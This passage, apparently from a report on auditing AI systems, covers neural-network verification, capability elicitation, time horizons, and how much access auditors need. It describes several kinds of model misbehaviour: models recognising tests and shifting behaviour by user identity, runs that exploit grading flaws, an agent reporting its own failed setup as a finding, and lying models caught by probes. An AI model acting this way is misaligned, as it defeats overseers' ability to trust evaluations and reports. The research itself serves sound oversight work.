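The counterexample confirmed a disagreement between the network and the lookup table that had also appeared in simulations, though a test set might have missed it. The researchers planned to fix the disagreement by retraining the network.

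Proofs take longer when they cover a wider range of inputs. Katz and colleagues also tested *local robustness*, the rule that the decision stays the same when each input changes by at most δ. Around one sample point, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove this for δ = 0.01 and 4 hours for δ = 0.1.

They also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. Checking a counterexample is easy, since anyone can run the network on it. To show that finding one can be hard, the proof turns a famously hard logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle asks for true or false values that satisfy a list of conditions like "a or b or c". With true as 1 and false as 0, the expression

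1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

equals 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 if none is. Adding up these expressions for *n* conditions gives *n* only if all the conditions hold. A verifier that could always tell quickly whether the network's output can reach *n* could therefore solve any such puzzle quickly. (The full proof adds units that force each input close to 0 or 1.)

### The 2026 competition

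Real networks are often much easier to verify than this worst case, and verifiers have improved a lot since Reluplex. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report how 13 tools performed on cloud computers of equal cost. Each case has a network, a rule and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150.

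The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Since the entrants voted on which sets of cases to include, this isn't an estimate of how often verification works on networks in general. The winner's results on five of the sets vary widely:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs covered by each case | Time limit per case | Solved |
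|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | A range of flight situations | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence filters | 4,000 | A box around one sentence's rewordings | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Small changes to one photo | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Small changes to one image | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
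| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Very small changes to one image | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |

Three tools solved every ACAS Xu case, including the five on which Reluplex had timed out. The proofs for VGG-16, the largest network, cover much less. Each applies only to small changes to one photo, and in some cases only to changes to a single pixel.

The vision transformers are about two thousand times smaller than VGG-16, yet the winner solved only 61.5% of their cases. The benchmark's designers had removed cases that a basic method could prove and those where they found a counterexample. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 cases. We can't tell from this set whether those proofs are valid, because it has few or no known violations that a faulty verifier could wrongly report as proved. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other sets.

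Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, which gave one, gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Vibecheck, which researchers wrote with Claude Code in two months, came second with no recorded errors. An auditor who relies on a verifier is trusting that its code is correct. The organizers eventually want tools to produce proofs for the rules they claim to have verified. Many verification methods also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so the result can differ in borderline cases.

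### Why proofs get harder with scale

Larger networks have more units to split, and the bounds tend to get looser with each layer. In the drone example, interval propagation overstated the highest possible output by a factor of two. If it did the same at each of 20 layers, the final bound would be about a million times too high.

Transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, also have attention layers, which calculate how much each word should draw on the others. These layers use exponentials and multiply quantities that all depend on the input. A ReLU becomes a straight line once the verifier has fixed its case, but these products and exponentials stay curved, so some error remains after every split. Because the general problem is hard, verifiers for large networks are usually "sound but incomplete", as *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) puts it. If their code is correct,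 they don't approve false claims, but they often can't determine whether a claim is true.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but it may become less accurate. One such image classifier in the competition got 57% of ordinary test images right, and the winning verifier could prove only 35% of the classifier's answers both correct and stable under small changes. For language models, *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues against the related idea of limiting how sharply the output can change, because such limits prevent attention from focusing narrowly on particular words, as some tasks require.

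Researchers have extended this work to GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters, but only for very limited claims. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) checks whether the model's next-word choice stays the same when the numbers representing the input change very slightly. For changes within a radius of 0.002, the method certified 40% of 50 samples. This is weaker than a full proof because the method depends on a safety factor. The researchers set it at 2 because a factor of 1.5 certified more samples but produced some unsound results. A frontier model with 500 billion parameters would be about 4,000 times larger than GPT-2.

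The number of possible prompts is another obstacle. According to *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, a practical proof needs a more structured set of inputs, such as all dates written in one format.

Even a verifier that could handle a frontier model would need a mathematically stated rule to prove. For the aircraft networks, a rule can be as simple as "the score for 'clear of conflict' is not the lowest". For the claim that a chatbot won't help with a biological weapon, the safe set *S* would have to include every harmless answer and exclude every harmful one. Nobody knows how to define that set mathematically, and the same paragraph about growing bacteria may be harmless in one conversation and dangerous in another. A developer could train a second model to label the answers and use its labels as the rule, but the proof would then show only that the second model labels the chatbot's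 answers as harmless, and some of those labels could be wrong.

### Compact proofs

Understanding how a network works can make a proof shorter. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using transformers with one attention layer and about 8,300 parameters. Each transformer reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, so a computer can try them all. This takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and shows that the 151 models they trained were right 99.92% of the time on average.

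The researchers found from the weights that the models give exponentially more attention to larger numbers and copy the numbers they attend to. They also proved that if a model gets certain simple sequences right, each with at most three different numbers, it must also get a longer list of related sequences right. Checking only the simple sequences takes about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer than checking every sequence, and guarantees an accuracy of about 95% on average. Proofs with around 2²¹ operations guaranteed about 70% at best. These guarantees cover accuracy across all inputs, but unlike the aircraft proofs, they allow some wrong answers.

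Every simplification introduces a small error, and the proof has to assume that these errors combine in the worst possible way. When Gross and colleagues simplified the matrices in the attention calculation separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that larger networks will often have this problem, because there may be no short explanation of why the errors mostly cancel out.

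Later compact proofs cover transformers that do modular addition (clock arithmetic) and related operations, according to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026). People wrote the earlier proofs by hand, which the paper describes as the main obstacle to using the method on larger models. It tries to build proofs from a sparse crosscoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into features shared across layers, but leaves part of the attention mechanism for future work. *BlockCert* (2025) aims for weaker certificates, which cover one transformer block at a time on a chosen set of prompts and so don't rule out attacks that use other prompts.

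### Proving part of a larger system

When a small part of a large system does a critical job, a proof about that part can still be useful. A drone might use a large network to interpret camera images and a small one to control its flight. In one set of competition cases, entrants had to determine whether a flight-control network with just 275 parameters would keep a drone stable. The winner settled all 80 cases, proving 68 and finding counterexamples for the other 12. But the proofs apply to a simplified version of the drone's physics, which another small network approximates.

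A small filter could also screen requests before they reach a chatbot, and the competition's two sentence filters are based on this idea. One screens for users asking whether they are talking to a machine, and the other for medical questions. A language model first converts each sentence into 30 numbers. To define a rule, the designers generated rewordings of a sentence and took the smallest box containing all their numbers. The filter had to classify every point in the box correctly.

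The rule held in 418 cases and failed in 662, even though the designers had trained the filters to resist rewording. Some of the failures may not matter, because a box can contain points that no real sentence would produce. But a new rewording may fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that converts sentences into numbers, so an attacker could look for wordings that it converts badly.

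A proof covers only the rule that somebody wrote down, which may be the wrong one. Most of the ACAS Xu research concerned the networks' advice at a single moment. In flight, each turn changes the positions of the aircraft and therefore the next input. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) analyzed the whole sequence of turns and found encounters that ended in collisions. The earlier proofs could all still be correct, because none had established that the aircraft wouldn't collide.

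A rule can also be too strict. In the Reluplex tests, 35 networks broke the rule that "clear of conflict" should never score worst when the intruder is distant and slow. The researchers later accepted this behavior because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice.

The bank's auditor would have to choose a rule just as carefully. A verifier could compare two copies of the loan model to prove that switching an applicant's recorded sex never changes the decision. If the bank had removed sex from the inputs, the proof would be trivial, and the model could still discriminate through an input such as occupation. The five-point limit on the approval gap would catch that, but the gap depends on who applies, so the auditor can't prove from the weights alone that the model meets the limit and still needs the sample of past applications.

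## Finding out what a frontier model is capable of

The bank's loan model only turns an application into a score, so the auditor never has to ask what else it could do. A general-purpose model can do whatever people find a way to make it do, and nobody, including its developer, has a complete list of its capabilities.

Auditors of frontier models therefore examine what a model can do as well as how it behaves. The leading developers have promised, in published safety frameworks, to strengthen safeguards once a model can do certain dangerous things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. To check whether a company has kept that promise, an auditor has to know whether its model can do these things. Watching the model in ordinary use isn't enough to find out, because a model that can write a working attack program may still refuse everyone who asks for one.

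### Why a score is a lower bound

If a model fails a hacking task in an audit, the task may be too hard for it, but the instructions may also have been confusing, or the model may have lacked a tool that any real attacker would have. A genuine success proves that the model has the ability, but a failure with one setup doesn't prove that it lacks it. The reliability of a capability score therefore depends on *elicitation*, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do in a test.

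Luck also affects what an audit finds. If a model solves a task on 5% of its attempts, an auditor who runs six attempts has about a 74% chance of seeing them all fail, and so will probably record a zero. An attacker who makes 50 attempts has a 92% chance of at least one success.

A model's score depends partly on the prompt, the *scaffold* and the token budget. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions and lets it work through a task in many steps. The token budget limits how much the model can read and write before the test stops. Further training can also change the score. A model that its developer has trained to refuse questions about pathogens may score close to zero on them even if it could otherwise answer them correctly, and anyone who has the weights can try to train the refusals away.

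Small weaknesses in a setup can add up to a large one. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) illustrates this with nine factors that each preserve 90% of a model's performance, but together leave only 0.9⁹, or 39%. The calculation treats the factors as independent, which they aren't, since a good scaffold can partly make up for a poor prompt.

Auditors can't rely on published research to learn what a frontier model can do, because much of it covers older models and doesn't state how they were set up. Gringras and Salahshoor screened 18,574 papers that evaluate language models and found that the typical paper tested models well behind the best available at the time. Only 21% of full-text articles on models with a reasoning mode disclosed whether it was on.

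### An elicitation, step by step

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR, a research nonprofit, measures what AI agents can do. The evaluators first get access to the model and learn how it behaves. For an unreleased model, that includes setting up access controls and debugging an unfamiliar interface.

They then try the model on a small *development set* of tasks to choose a scaffold, which may be a simple loop or a commercial coding tool such as Claude Code, and to fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. For example, a model might solve a problem but submit the answer in a format that the grading program can't read.

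They run the larger *test set* only after that. The two sets need to be separate because the scaffold could otherwise be tailored to the test tasks. An evaluator who kept adjusting it until the model passed them would learn little about how the model does on new tasks. METR makes six independent runs at each task, about 1,000 in all. Each run is one complete attempt, in which the model uses its tools over many steps until it finishes or reaches a limit.

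Finally, the evaluators look for runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task, because counting these as successes would make the lower bound invalid. Programs flag suspicious runs, and several people review them. The evaluators also check whether the model had enough tokens, since too few could make it fail tasks it is able to do. The runs could in theory finish in a day, but software breaks and tasks need repairs, so the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

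### How much the budget matters

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measured how the token budget affects evaluation results. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026), they ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models on five benchmarks with far more tokens than most published tests allow. When a run grew too long for the model to read at once, the scaffold replaced the earlier part with a summary. The models could submit up to 999 answers per run, and a task counted as solved if any answer was right.

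| Benchmark | Typical published budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
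| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. The two software benchmarks gained little because published tests of them can already use generous token budgets. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on them by about 25%, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. On HealthBench, extra tokens barely helped at any budget. AISI suggests that compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running its code.

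McFadyen and colleagues also set the scaffold to report, in half the runs, whether each of the model's answers was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting answers raised the success rate by 25 points with this feedback and by 9 points without it. An auditor should choose between these figures based on the threat. A hacker finds out at once whether a break-in worked, but somebody following a model's advice on a chemical process may not learn for days that a step was wrong.

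Low token budgets have also hidden the most capability in hacking. Working with the security company Irregular, AISI found that recent models make productive use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than typical cyber tests allow. In its suite of short cyber tasks, AISI reports, models solved about 8% of the tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens. No model completed its simulated network attack, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

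An auditor can learn more from a curve of scores at rising budgets than from a single score. If the curve is still climbing when the test stops, the model's true limit is higher. A flat curve is better evidence that the model has reached its limit, but McFadyen and colleagues warn that a different scaffold or set of tools might raise scores again. High-budget runs are expensive, so AISI is trying to forecast their results from cheaper runs.

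The scaffold's effect is harder to isolate because evaluators often change the scaffold and the model together. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an agent completes a real freelance project at least as well as a paid professional did. The best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects when the index came out, and Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. But the newer models also had stronger scaffolds, so the scores can't show how much of the improvement came from the model. Gringras and Salahshoor's estimate that an agent keeps only 53% of its performance with a weaker scaffold has the same problem, because their comparison also switched to an older model.

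### Time horizons

A benchmark score of 60% means little to someone who doesn't know the questions. METR instead measures a model's ability by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks the model can complete.

To get those times, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and asks them to do the tasks as fast as they can. For most tasks, it takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. The suite has more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can grade each one. METR then fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the model's results. With task length on a logarithmic scale, the curve is

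P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where *t* is the human time for the task, *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the *50% time horizon*, the length at which the model succeeds half the time. Take a model with a horizon of two hours and a *β* of 1. It should solve 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is only 30 minutes.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the model works on them, which is usually much less than the human time. It is also an average, and a model's success may vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take humans 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR's contractors come to each task with no background, so a two-hour task is closer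 to what a new hire could do in two hours than to what an experienced employee could.

Like any other score, a horizon depends on the token budget. For the best current models, AISI's estimate of the 80% horizon on its cyber tasks rises from about 2 hours to about 14 when the budget goes from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. The longest tasks need the most tokens, so a low cap cuts them off first. A low cap also understates progress, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. Over the past year, AISI's trend line for frontier models was about 60% steeper at the higher budget. A regulator relying on the low-budget figures would have underestimated how capable the models were and how fast they were improving.

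The method becomes unreliable when models can solve most of the tasks. In May 2026, when METR added an early result for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current suite. Under the formula with *β* at 1, a model with a 32-hour horizon should solve 80% of eight-hour tasks, and a model with a 64-hour horizon should solve 89%. In a suite with ten such tasks, doubling the horizon adds only about one solved task. Telling the two models apart would take many longer tasks, and somebody would have to pay professionals to spend days or weeks on each.

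Evaluators can restore the ranking by lowering the token budget until the models start failing again, but an auditor who wants to know the most a model can do needs the result without the cap. In a review of possible measures, METR describes an "expenditure horizon", the largest budget at which an agent does at least as well as people who spend the same amount. This horizon has no finite value once agents match or outperform people at every budget. Auditors can still compare what an agent and a person would each cost to reach a fixed score, although this measures the price of an ability and not its limit.

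### Benchmarks and real work

A test score can also overstate what a model could do outside the test, because most benchmarks use tidy tasks that a program can grade. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index and also tests models on its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports how six models did on that work. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, not even the two at the top of the index.

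*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains the grading in its account of an earlier round. Each task has a list of requirements that a human employee's work would have to meet, and the score is the share that the model's work meets. A model that scores 65% has still failed the task, because somebody has to find and fix the remaining faults. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

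In that October round, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 led with 65% each, and their index scores were also close. The round had only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*), so one or two can shift an average noticeably. An index can also hide differences between fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* shows that GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 overall but trailed it on software engineering.

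For an audit, a benchmark score is therefore a lower bound on performance at the benchmark's own tasks and only a rough guide to anything else. Building a weapon or running a long criminal campaign is probably more like Epoch's messy assignments than like an exam.

### Measuring help to people

For biological and chemical weapons, the main worry is that a model could help someone do something they couldn't have done alone. Question-and-answer tests are a quick way to check this. Experts scored 38% on AISI's biology questions and 48% on its chemistry questions, and AISI reports that frontier models have far surpassed the experts' biology score. But someone with the right answers can still fail in the laboratory, so AISI also tests whether models can write laboratory protocols and troubleshoot experiments.

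A *human uplift study* directly measures how much a model helps people do a task. Researchers randomly assign people with similar skills to two groups. Both groups attempt the same task with ordinary internet access, but only one can use the model. The uplift is the difference in how well the two groups do. The task has to be a harmless stand-in that needs the same skills as the dangerous task, and experts have to judge how closely the two tasks match.

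Studies like this need many participants. Suppose 10% of novices would succeed without the model and 20% with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 200 people in each group. If the task is laboratory work, every participant needs supervision, equipment and perhaps several weeks. Researchers can't speed this up by buying more computers, as they can with agent runs, and the developer may release a better model before they finish. Written tasks are faster but don't test manual skill.

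The result is also a lower bound. Novices may ask poor questions or give up on a model that could have helped them, so a study that finds no uplift doesn't rule it out for more persistent users. But volunteers with a supplied laboratory and a clear assignment have advantages that a lone criminal lacks. According to the technology news site DIGIT, AISI has reported that models help non-experts succeed at laboratory work they couldn't do before. If so, auditors can no longer count on a lack of practical skill to stop people from misusing a model.

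### Models that recognize a test

All these measurements assume that the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. It can bias a result either way. The model might behave well because someone is checking, or badly because it treats the situation as a simulation in which nobody gets hurt.

Researchers measure how well a model can tell tests from real use by showing it transcripts of both and asking which are which. The usual score is the AUROC, the chance that the model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Needham and colleagues systematically tested nine frontier models on 1,000 transcripts in 2025. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best overall score was 0.83 and that scores reached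 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

Li and colleagues built a newer version with 746 transcripts and tested 12 models on it. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest within its family. Part of the earlier method proved unreliable because a question that draws out one model's awareness may barely work on another, so they chose up to five questions separately for each model. Every model rated real conversations with Claude as less test-like than real conversations with GPT or Gemini models, so a different mix of transcripts could change the rankings.

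These scores are best read as an upper bound on how often models notice tests unprompted, because the researchers asked them outright. This assumes that the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked. A high score also doesn't show that a model acts on what it notices. Evaluators can look for signs of recognition in the reasoning that many models write before they answer, but a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. Auditors with white-box access can also check the model's internal activations.

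In August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, measured a related effect. Their paper, *user awareness in frontier models*, examines whether a model's behavior depends on who seems to be asking. The researchers gave Claude models the names, email addresses and backgrounds of 280 people: 70 well-known figures in AI, 70 invented colleagues of those figures, 70 celebrities from other fields and 70 ordinary Americans. The models then did tasks unrelated to the user's identity, such as grading answers and predicting their own choices in a dilemma.

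With the AI figures, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said it would, and it graded slightly more harshly. The shifts were much larger for a few people. With Amanda Askell, who leads Claude's character training, Claude was 5 points less confident and 7 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. With the linguist Emily Bender, a critic of the AI industry, it was 14 points more likely to treat such requests as suspicious.

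Askell's shift in confidence was nearly eight standard deviations outside the ordinary range, much more than would be expected by chance among 280 people. When Zhong and colleagues repeated that comparison on 24 models from several companies, 22 were less confident with her than with ordinary users, 16 of them by a statistically significant margin. The shift became harder to detect from the models' written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the user's identity in 30% of its reasoning traces, and the latest Claude and GPT models did so in under 3%, although their behavior still shifted. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, at 63%.

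The average effects are too small to overturn most test results, and the tasks were mild. But Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, gives the model a logged-in user's account email address, so an auditor with an address at a well-known safety organization might see somewhat different behavior than other customers do. Using an ordinary-looking account would be an easy precaution. Many tests, by contrast, use invented people and companies, so they can't reveal behavior that depends on real ones.

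Specialists disagree about the remedy. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that "you need to find a way to sample the model when it doesn't think ..." (*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and worked on its study, isn't convinced by sampling random interactions because it "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen".

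Chiodo has the stronger case on everyday behavior. Real conversations are the inputs the model receives, so a random sample of them supports the failure-rate formulas, and they contain no staged scenario for the model to recognize. But Steinhardt's objection is hard to answer on capability. Ordinary customers don't use 50 million tokens to attack a simulated network, so a model could have that ability for months before it appeared in a sample. An auditor who waits for the first real case also misses the chance to prevent it.

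OpenAI researchers proposed a partial compromise in 2025. As Li and colleagues describe it, the evaluator takes a real conversation, deletes the model's last reply and has another model write a new one. Evaluators can use this method before release, and the requests come from real people. But the earlier replies still carry the style of the model that wrote them. Li and colleagues found that replacing as many as nine messages didn't remove the difference in how test-like the conversations seemed. The method also can't test how a model responds to a dangerous request that no past user has made.

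## How much access, data and computing an auditor needs

An auditor can test a frontier model only through the access its developer provides, which for most outsiders is black-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors should have deeper access. Companies have resisted giving it, mainly to protect trade secrets and private data.

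### The dispute over black-box access

One argument for deeper access is that there are too many possible prompts to test them all. An auditor who sees only outputs has to guess which prompts will make the model fail. With white-box access, the auditor can calculate gradients, which show how a small change to each part of the input would alter the output, and use them to search for inputs that cause failures. The auditor can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to test whether a dangerous ability is gone or the model has only learned to refuse.

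Black-box tests also can't show which part of a system produced a result. If a chatbot refuses a request, the model may have refused, or a filter may have blocked the request before it reached the model. A user who gets around the filter would then be using a model that nobody has tested on its own. Casper and colleagues also want "outside-the-box" access to code, documentation, training data and the developer's own test results. These help an auditor decide where to look.

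Google took the opposite position in 2021, while lobbying on the EU's AI Act. It claimed that there would always be better ways to check a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. But access does carry risks to trade secrets, to the controls that prevent misuse and to the privacy of people in the data, according to *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties*, a document from the US government's NTIA. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that even output probabilities can reveal part of a model's design.

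Some academics have sided partly with the companies. In *Auditing AI*, Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, which shows how the car behaves in a collision without anyone inspecting every component. They think such access is often "more than enough", for example to check whether a model treats racial groups differently. They would consider capping the number of queries, because in theory an auditor with unlimited queries could reconstruct the model. They also doubt that auditors could learn much from training data alone, since the same data can produce a hiring model that discriminates or one that doesn't.

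Auditors also have an interest in how much access they get. Three of Casper's co-authors worked at Apollo Research, which evaluates frontier models. Apollo Research (2026) has since argued that evaluation awareness makes white-box access necessary, because a deceptive model that recognizes a test could appear harmless to auditors who see only its outputs.

### Measuring what access is worth

Part of this dispute can be settled by experiment. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much better an audit gets with more access, more queries and more computing. (Cen is also the first author of the crash-test comparison.)

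In the experiments, a small neural network called a *probe* acts as the auditor. It receives what an auditor with a given level of access could see, and it outputs a verdict. The lowest level of access is the model's final output. The next adds the numerical score or word probabilities behind that output, and further levels add the model's hidden layers one at a time, starting with the one closest to the output. The researchers measured data by the number of queries and computing by the number of parameters in the probe. They trained a separate probe for each combination of access, data and computing, and repeated each combination 64 times with different random settings.

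They then drew *level curves*, which work like contour lines on a map. Every point on a curve is a combination of resources that gives the same audit quality. If the same curve includes a point with deep access and few queries and another with shallow access and many queries, an auditor can trade one resource for the other. If the curve runs parallel to the access axis, more access doesn't improve the audit.

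The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference in average decisions between two groups. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers that make yes/no decisions from five numbers, one of which marks the group. To get a wide range of gaps, they rewarded some classifiers for treating the groups differently and penalized others for it. A probe then estimated the gaps of unseen classifiers, using 4 to 100 queries per estimate.

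More queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, provided the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. A bigger probe reduced it by 2 to 10 points, and access to the hidden layers by only 1 to 3. The gap the auditor is measuring is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs contain what the auditor needs. A bank's auditor with thousands of applications could count the approvals, and would probably need the model's internals even less.

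The second task was to catch a developer giving false answers. Using 1,500 similar classifiers, the researchers paired each honest answer with a false one. They produced the false answer by running the classifier on a different input and presenting the result as the answer to the original query. To make this hard to spot, they chose the nearest input that reversed the decision with about the same confidence.

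The measure is again the AUROC, here the chance that the probe rates a random false answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. Probes given only the yes/no decision scored about 0.50, no better than guessing, regardless of their size or the number of queries, because a "no" looks the same whether it belongs to this applicant or another one.

Averaged over numbers of queries and probe sizes, the score behind the decision added 0.08 and the last hidden layer added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing. The first hidden layer, which is closest to the input and so probably retains the most information about it, added 0.05. With every layer visible, the average was about 0.69, so the probes still made many mistakes.

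The cheating developer in this experiment reports real internal values, but for the wrong input. A developer could also make up the internal values, although values that are consistent across several layers are harder to fake than a single answer. An auditor with the weights could run the query themselves, but would still need to know that the company uses the same weights for its customers.

For the third task, the researchers used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. In each transcript, a user asked whether a statement was true, and a separate instruction told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The researchers counted a wrong answer as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and otherwise got that statement right. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instruction.

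Access to the hidden layer closest to the output raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. The probes scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, and 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, so adding the layer helped slightly more than having thirty times as many transcripts. With both the layer and 3,000 transcripts, they scored 0.98.

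| Task | What more access added | What more queries added | What a bigger probe added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating a fairness gap | 1–3 points less error | 4–10 points less error, with larger probes | 2–10 points less error |
| Detecting false answers | AUROC from 0.50 to about 0.69 | Gains up to about 100 queries per classifier | Little, except for the smallest probes |
| Detecting lies | 0.13 from one hidden layer, then almost nothing | 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | At most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts |

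Results varied between the language models in ways the averages don't show. Probes using only the reply text scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral's model. Unlike with the other models, deeper layers kept improving the results on Mistral's, and extra transcripts could make up for missing layers. A legal access requirement based on tests of one model could therefore be too strict or too lenient for another.

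### New kinds of lies

Goyal and colleagues also tested the same probes, without retraining, on three new kinds of lies. In the first, the model denies knowing something when a user says they mean harm. In the second, it chooses a different answer under that kind of pressure than it would in neutral conditions. In the third, as part of a game, it contradicts its established description of itself.

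With all available layers and 3,000 transcripts, the average AUROC was 0.99 on familiar lies and 0.67 on new ones. On lies about choices, the probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing. More training data slightly lowered scores on average. With access to hidden layers, scores on new lies held steady up to about 560 transcripts and then declined. Deeper access also lowered scores on lies about choices. Only larger probes helped consistently, and making them 25 times as large added just 0.03.

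The researchers suggest that the probes may have learned to recognize traces of the instruction to deceive, which wouldn't be there when a model lies for another reason. An auditor mostly worries about lies the model wasn't told to tell, so 0.67 is probably a better guide than 0.99 to how well such a probe would work in a real audit.

### What the level curves leave out

To draw a level curve, a researcher has to know each model's true fairness gap and which replies are lies, and has to have every level of access. An auditor of a frontier model has neither that knowledge nor that access. The published maps also show the best of the 64 runs as judged on the test data, and an auditor without that knowledge couldn't tell which run was best. But the maps don't set an upper limit on what an auditor could achieve, because somebody might invent a better probe.

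The first two tasks used tiny models and synthetic data. The third used fairly large language models, but only one type of audit and a ready-made set of transcripts. Goyal and colleagues leave open how the curves would look for large models on other tasks.

They also tested access only as far as the hidden layers, without fine-tuning, gradients or training data, which are a good part of what Casper and colleagues were asking for. None of the tasks involves measuring a dangerous capability or finding a backdoor. In an earlier experiment, a team with the weights and training data found a model's hidden objective, but a team with only outside access did not. "Computing" here doesn't include the tokens that the audited model uses, as it would in a capability test. The finding that bigger probes rarely help to catch lies therefore doesn't justify giving a hacking test a small token budget.

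Goyal and colleagues conclude that access, data and computing can be traded for one another, so auditors and companies can negotiate over how much of each to provide. Charnock and colleagues accept that deeper access can partly make up for a short audit, since output probabilities give more precise results from fewer samples. But they argue that one aspect of access generally can't replace another, because some backdoors can't be detected from the outside, however much documentation the auditor has.

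Goyal's results support both positions. A fairness auditor who can't see inside the model can make up for it with queries, but an auditor looking for false answers can't, at least with this kind of probe, because the score stays at 0.50 however many queries they make.

### When the developer falsifies the answers

A company that knows an audit is coming can show the auditor a fairer model than the one its customers get, or alter some of the answers its usual model gives. Researchers call this *fairwashing* when it hides discrimination. Regulators usually have to announce their audits in advance, according to Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*. They cite two cases involving researchers who worked with Meta. In one, the data Meta supplied was inconsistent, and in the other, Facebook's recommendation algorithm reportedly behaved differently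 before and during the study. Neither case proves that Meta intended to deceive anyone.

Suppose a bank's model approves 60% of men and 40% of women, and an auditor submits 1,000 applications from each group. The bank can hide the gap by changing only 200 of its 2,000 answers, from rejection to approval for women, while still using the unchanged model for its customers.

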